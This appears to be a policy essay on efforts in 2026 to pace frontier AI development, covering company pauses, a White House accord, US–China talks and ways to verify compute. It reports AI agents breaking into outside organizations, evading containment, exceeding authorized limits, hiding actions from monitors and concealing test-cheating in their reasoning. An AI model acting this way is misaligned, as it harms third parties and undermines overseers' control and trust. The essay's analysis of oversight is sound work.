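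In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and how to enforce those bans. They gave examples, such as systems copying themselves without permission, but left the list to governments. No such agreement existed at the beginning of December 2026.

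### What happened to the promise in 2026

Under the rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause on its own unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin that includes this change. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker document that Anthropic wrote alongside its policy. That document does not bind the company when it uses models internally. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost the company money, including its clash with the Pentagon. Anthropic rewrote its policy in public, unlike the American redefinition of torture.

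Both companies then held back several times in the second half of the year:

| Month | Developer | What it held back | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training, for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| August | Anthropic | Some riskier kinds of training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into outside organizations during tests |
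| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, until January at the earliest | None, according to Amodei |

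An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had already appeared, and Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of it. Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped that companies would act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events". The letter and the break-ins came close together, so we cannot tell which had more effect on the pauses. A company whose software has just attacked a third party also has legal reasons to pause and investigate.

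OpenAI's September pause in training ended less than two weeks after the incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These changes improved containment, and OpenAI then went on building the same kind of model.

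On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he went further, saying that Anthropic had moved the start of *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, it had also postponed the general release of some advanced models, and Amodei said it would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January.

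The November delay is the best evidence that the norm affects behaviour, because Amodei described it as a precaution and no incident had forced it. The delay was also modest, since smaller research projects continued and Anthropic had announced two new models on 9 November. On 5 November, the evaluation group METR had published a study of Anthropic's internal data, concluding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, six weeks of delay is equivalent to about twelve weeks of the previous year's work, so the delay matters, but Anthropic is still moving faster than before.

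In 2023, developers without adequate safeguards were expected to stop development. By the end of 2026, the leading companies mostly spoke of slowing down instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

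President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check the monitoring, to hire outside auditors, and to have a committee of the board make sure managers fix any problems the auditors find. None of these promises obliges a company to stop training. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

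The accord may still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If somebody sued a developer over damage caused by its AI agents, a court might ask why the developer lacked controls that its rivals had promised.

Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until early February 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do. Clayton said in October that the force was considering mandatory reporting of incidents. He cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

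Two proposals go further than the accord. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block the training or use of a model that poses unacceptable risks. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, and *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that some safety experts also consider Amodei's plan too weak. Trump has repeatedly rejected broad legislation.

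The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to the White House account in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, and had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the Shenzhen summit nine days later, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling AI technology to China days before the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A warning channel could limit the damage from an accident,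 but it does not restrict what either country's companies may train.

### Where the line would fall

A developer that follows the norm has to judge for itself how dangerous a model is and how good the safeguards are, and nobody can measure either well. Words such as "significantly" and "adequate" leave room to lower the standard without changing the text, as "severe" did in the definition of torture. The tests are also unreliable. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took real actions against instructions while still believing it was in a simulation, so a model's behavior in a test may not show how it will behave outside one.

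Several proposals would set clearer limits. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable new model to help build its successor. He wants to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train the next generation without people. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. A waiting period is clearer than most safety rules because anyone can count the days, but the company decides which models are capable enough to require one. Staff may use the new model for safety and security research during the wait, and that work can be hard to separate from research that makes models more capable.

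A limit on the computing power used to train AI would be the closest equivalent to the missile ranges in the INF Treaty. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, proposed that governments forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders think GPT-4 needed in 2022. Such a limit is exact, but better methods let developers train more capable models with the same computation, so governments would have to keep lowering it and argue about it each time.

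A ban on superintelligent AI would be hard to apply as an absolute rule, because developers would have to recognize the forbidden system before they finished building it. Legislators could use a measurable proxy, such as computing power, but they would then face the same problem of drift.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see the largest data centres fairly well. The research group Epoch AI estimates their power capacity from satellite pictures of cooling equipment and from building permits. With the power known, a rough calculation gives the most computation a site could have done:

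operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in effective use × seconds

A 100-megawatt site full of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, holds about 70,000 of them, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If they run at 35 per cent of that for 90 days, they do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A California law of 2025 covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶, so the site could have trained such a model in that time. A satellite picture cannot show whether the chips did that or spent those months answering customers' questions.

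Electricity use gives a better hint. In pre-training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, and Meta has reported that this made a data centre's demand jump by tens of megawatts. Serving customers produces a smoother load that follows the working day. But an operator can hide the jumps with batteries, and has an innocent reason to do so because the jumps strain the grid. *Reinforcement learning*, the later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, consists largely of generating answers, so from outside it looks much like serving customers.

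Governments could also track advanced chips, since a handful of companies design and make nearly all of them. When a chip answers a coded signal from a server at a known place, the delay limits how far away it can be, because nothing travels faster than light. A chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills in Congress that Amodei supports, would require checks on the location of exported chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The checks would help against smuggling, but they would not show what the chips are used for.

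Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods for closing this gap without exposing trade secrets. Some use security features inside chips, some use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and some rely on people, such as inspectors and whistleblowers. The researchers think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices. The study does not cover smaller projects.

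Until then, outsiders depend on people whom the companies let in. Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, on 15 October. The team has six members, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They cannot see customers' data, legal material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot forbid METR to publish, but it can ask for the removal of information in agreed categories. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promise but concludes that in practice the access falls short of it, because companies have intellectual property to protect.

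The evaluators' independence is another weak point. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there is no settled way to fund it and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. The American inspectors outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk worked for the rival government and had a treaty right to be there, whereas METR's staff need the permission of the company they evaluate.

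Evaluators can still find problems that nobody else would. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that its agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Because of such weaknesses, the company may miss a violation by its own agents, a problem that has no real parallel among the older norms.

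Secrecy also conflicts with safety here. Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's November study, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help others go faster. He is probably right, but the position is also convenient for a company with trade secrets.

### A simple rule that nobody outside can check

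Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch models that are planning to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores the work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. AI safety researchers have proposed a rule that the grader should never see the written reasoning, because if the grader penalises bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them.

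*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model learning to write software found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to do this. A little training that penalized such thoughts reduced the cheating, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning this in its reasoning. In July 2025, researchers from several rival laboratories jointly asked developers to preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning, which may not last.

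The rule draws about as clear a line as the zero-yield standard, because a grader either received the reasoning or did not. But a satellite or a power meter could not detect a violation, and the finished model is ambiguous evidence, since reasoning that shows no misconduct may come from an honest model or from one that has learned to look honest. An evaluator with access to the grading code could check, but this takes work because a large training run can use many graders, and a developer can break the rule by accident if one of them receives the whole transcript instead of the answer.

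A developer gains little by breaking the rule. Penalizing bad thoughts helps a little at first, and customers may prefer to read tidier reasoning, but the company loses a way to catch its own models misbehaving, so most developers have a selfish reason to comply. That could change if models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words turn out to be much better. Developers would then have a reason to give up readable reasoning, and a rule about who may read it would stop mattering.

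### What a violator gains, and how many must hold back

A company loses much more from a general pause. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that falls behind can lose customers within months. Its chips can keep serving existing models during a pause, so it mostly loses time. That loss grows as AI takes over more of the research, because a company with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner. The waiting period that Amodei proposes would therefore set a company back most when he thinks waiting matters most.

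Governments have a separate interest in capable models, because their intelligence agencies would like to be the first to find serious software flaws. In September, OpenAI's agents found one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, while testing OpenAI's defences. Amodei cites this kind of competition between governments as a reason not to stop, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. thezvi answers that the American lead over China is large enough to make a pause less risky than Amodei suggests.

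A norm on developing the most capable AI models would need fewer actors to hold back than the mine ban did, because perhaps ten companies can train models near the frontier. Nearly all of them are in the United States and China, so those two governments could bind most of them. But several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall a published model. If methods keep improving, reaching any given level of ability will take fewer chips, and more companies will be able to do it.

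In June Anthropic proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American reports that the company suggested agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The choice is awkward because China's absence from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty helped to end it, though Anthropic did say that all the leading laboratories would have to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) argues that the company still understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

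Amodei wants both cooperation with Beijing on safety and continued controls on chip exports. A Chinese official considering such an agreement could reasonably read it as a proposal to keep the United States ahead in AI.

### Could accidents create a taboo?

Those who expect a taboo can point to how fast behaviour changed after the break-ins. Fear of fallout in the 1950s also forced governments to defend nuclear testing, which they had considered routine, and AI companies now have to defend their speed in much the same way. Rivals have matched some of Anthropic's promises. Amodei claims that this happens partly through recruitment, because he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. Above all, an AI system that escapes control endangers the company that built it, whereas a landmine mainly endangers other people, so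 developers have a reason to hold back even when no one is watching.

Sceptics think the money and the military value are too great for a norm against developing the most capable models to hold. The incidents of 2026 were embarrassing, but Anthropic and OpenAI treated them largely as failures of containment, which better containment could fix. In a letter to Congress that it later withdrew, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests. A competitor can always conclude that it would have configured the tests properly. The nuclear taboo also concerns a weapon that governments can store for decades, while AI companies sell access to their models every day and could hardly make their own product unthinkable.

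The sceptics seem right to doubt that a taboo on building more capable AI in general will take hold, at least without an accident much worse than those of 2026. Letting a new model design its successor before anybody has examined it is a narrower act and easier to stigmatize. It could become something no respectable company admits to, because it sounds reckless and a rule against it would delay companies by weeks rather than years. Outsiders would still struggle to find out who was doing it in secret.

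Anthropic has to decide in January 2027 whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training. If it extends the delay while OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories continue, it will be following a commitment that it made in 2023 and dropped in February 2026.
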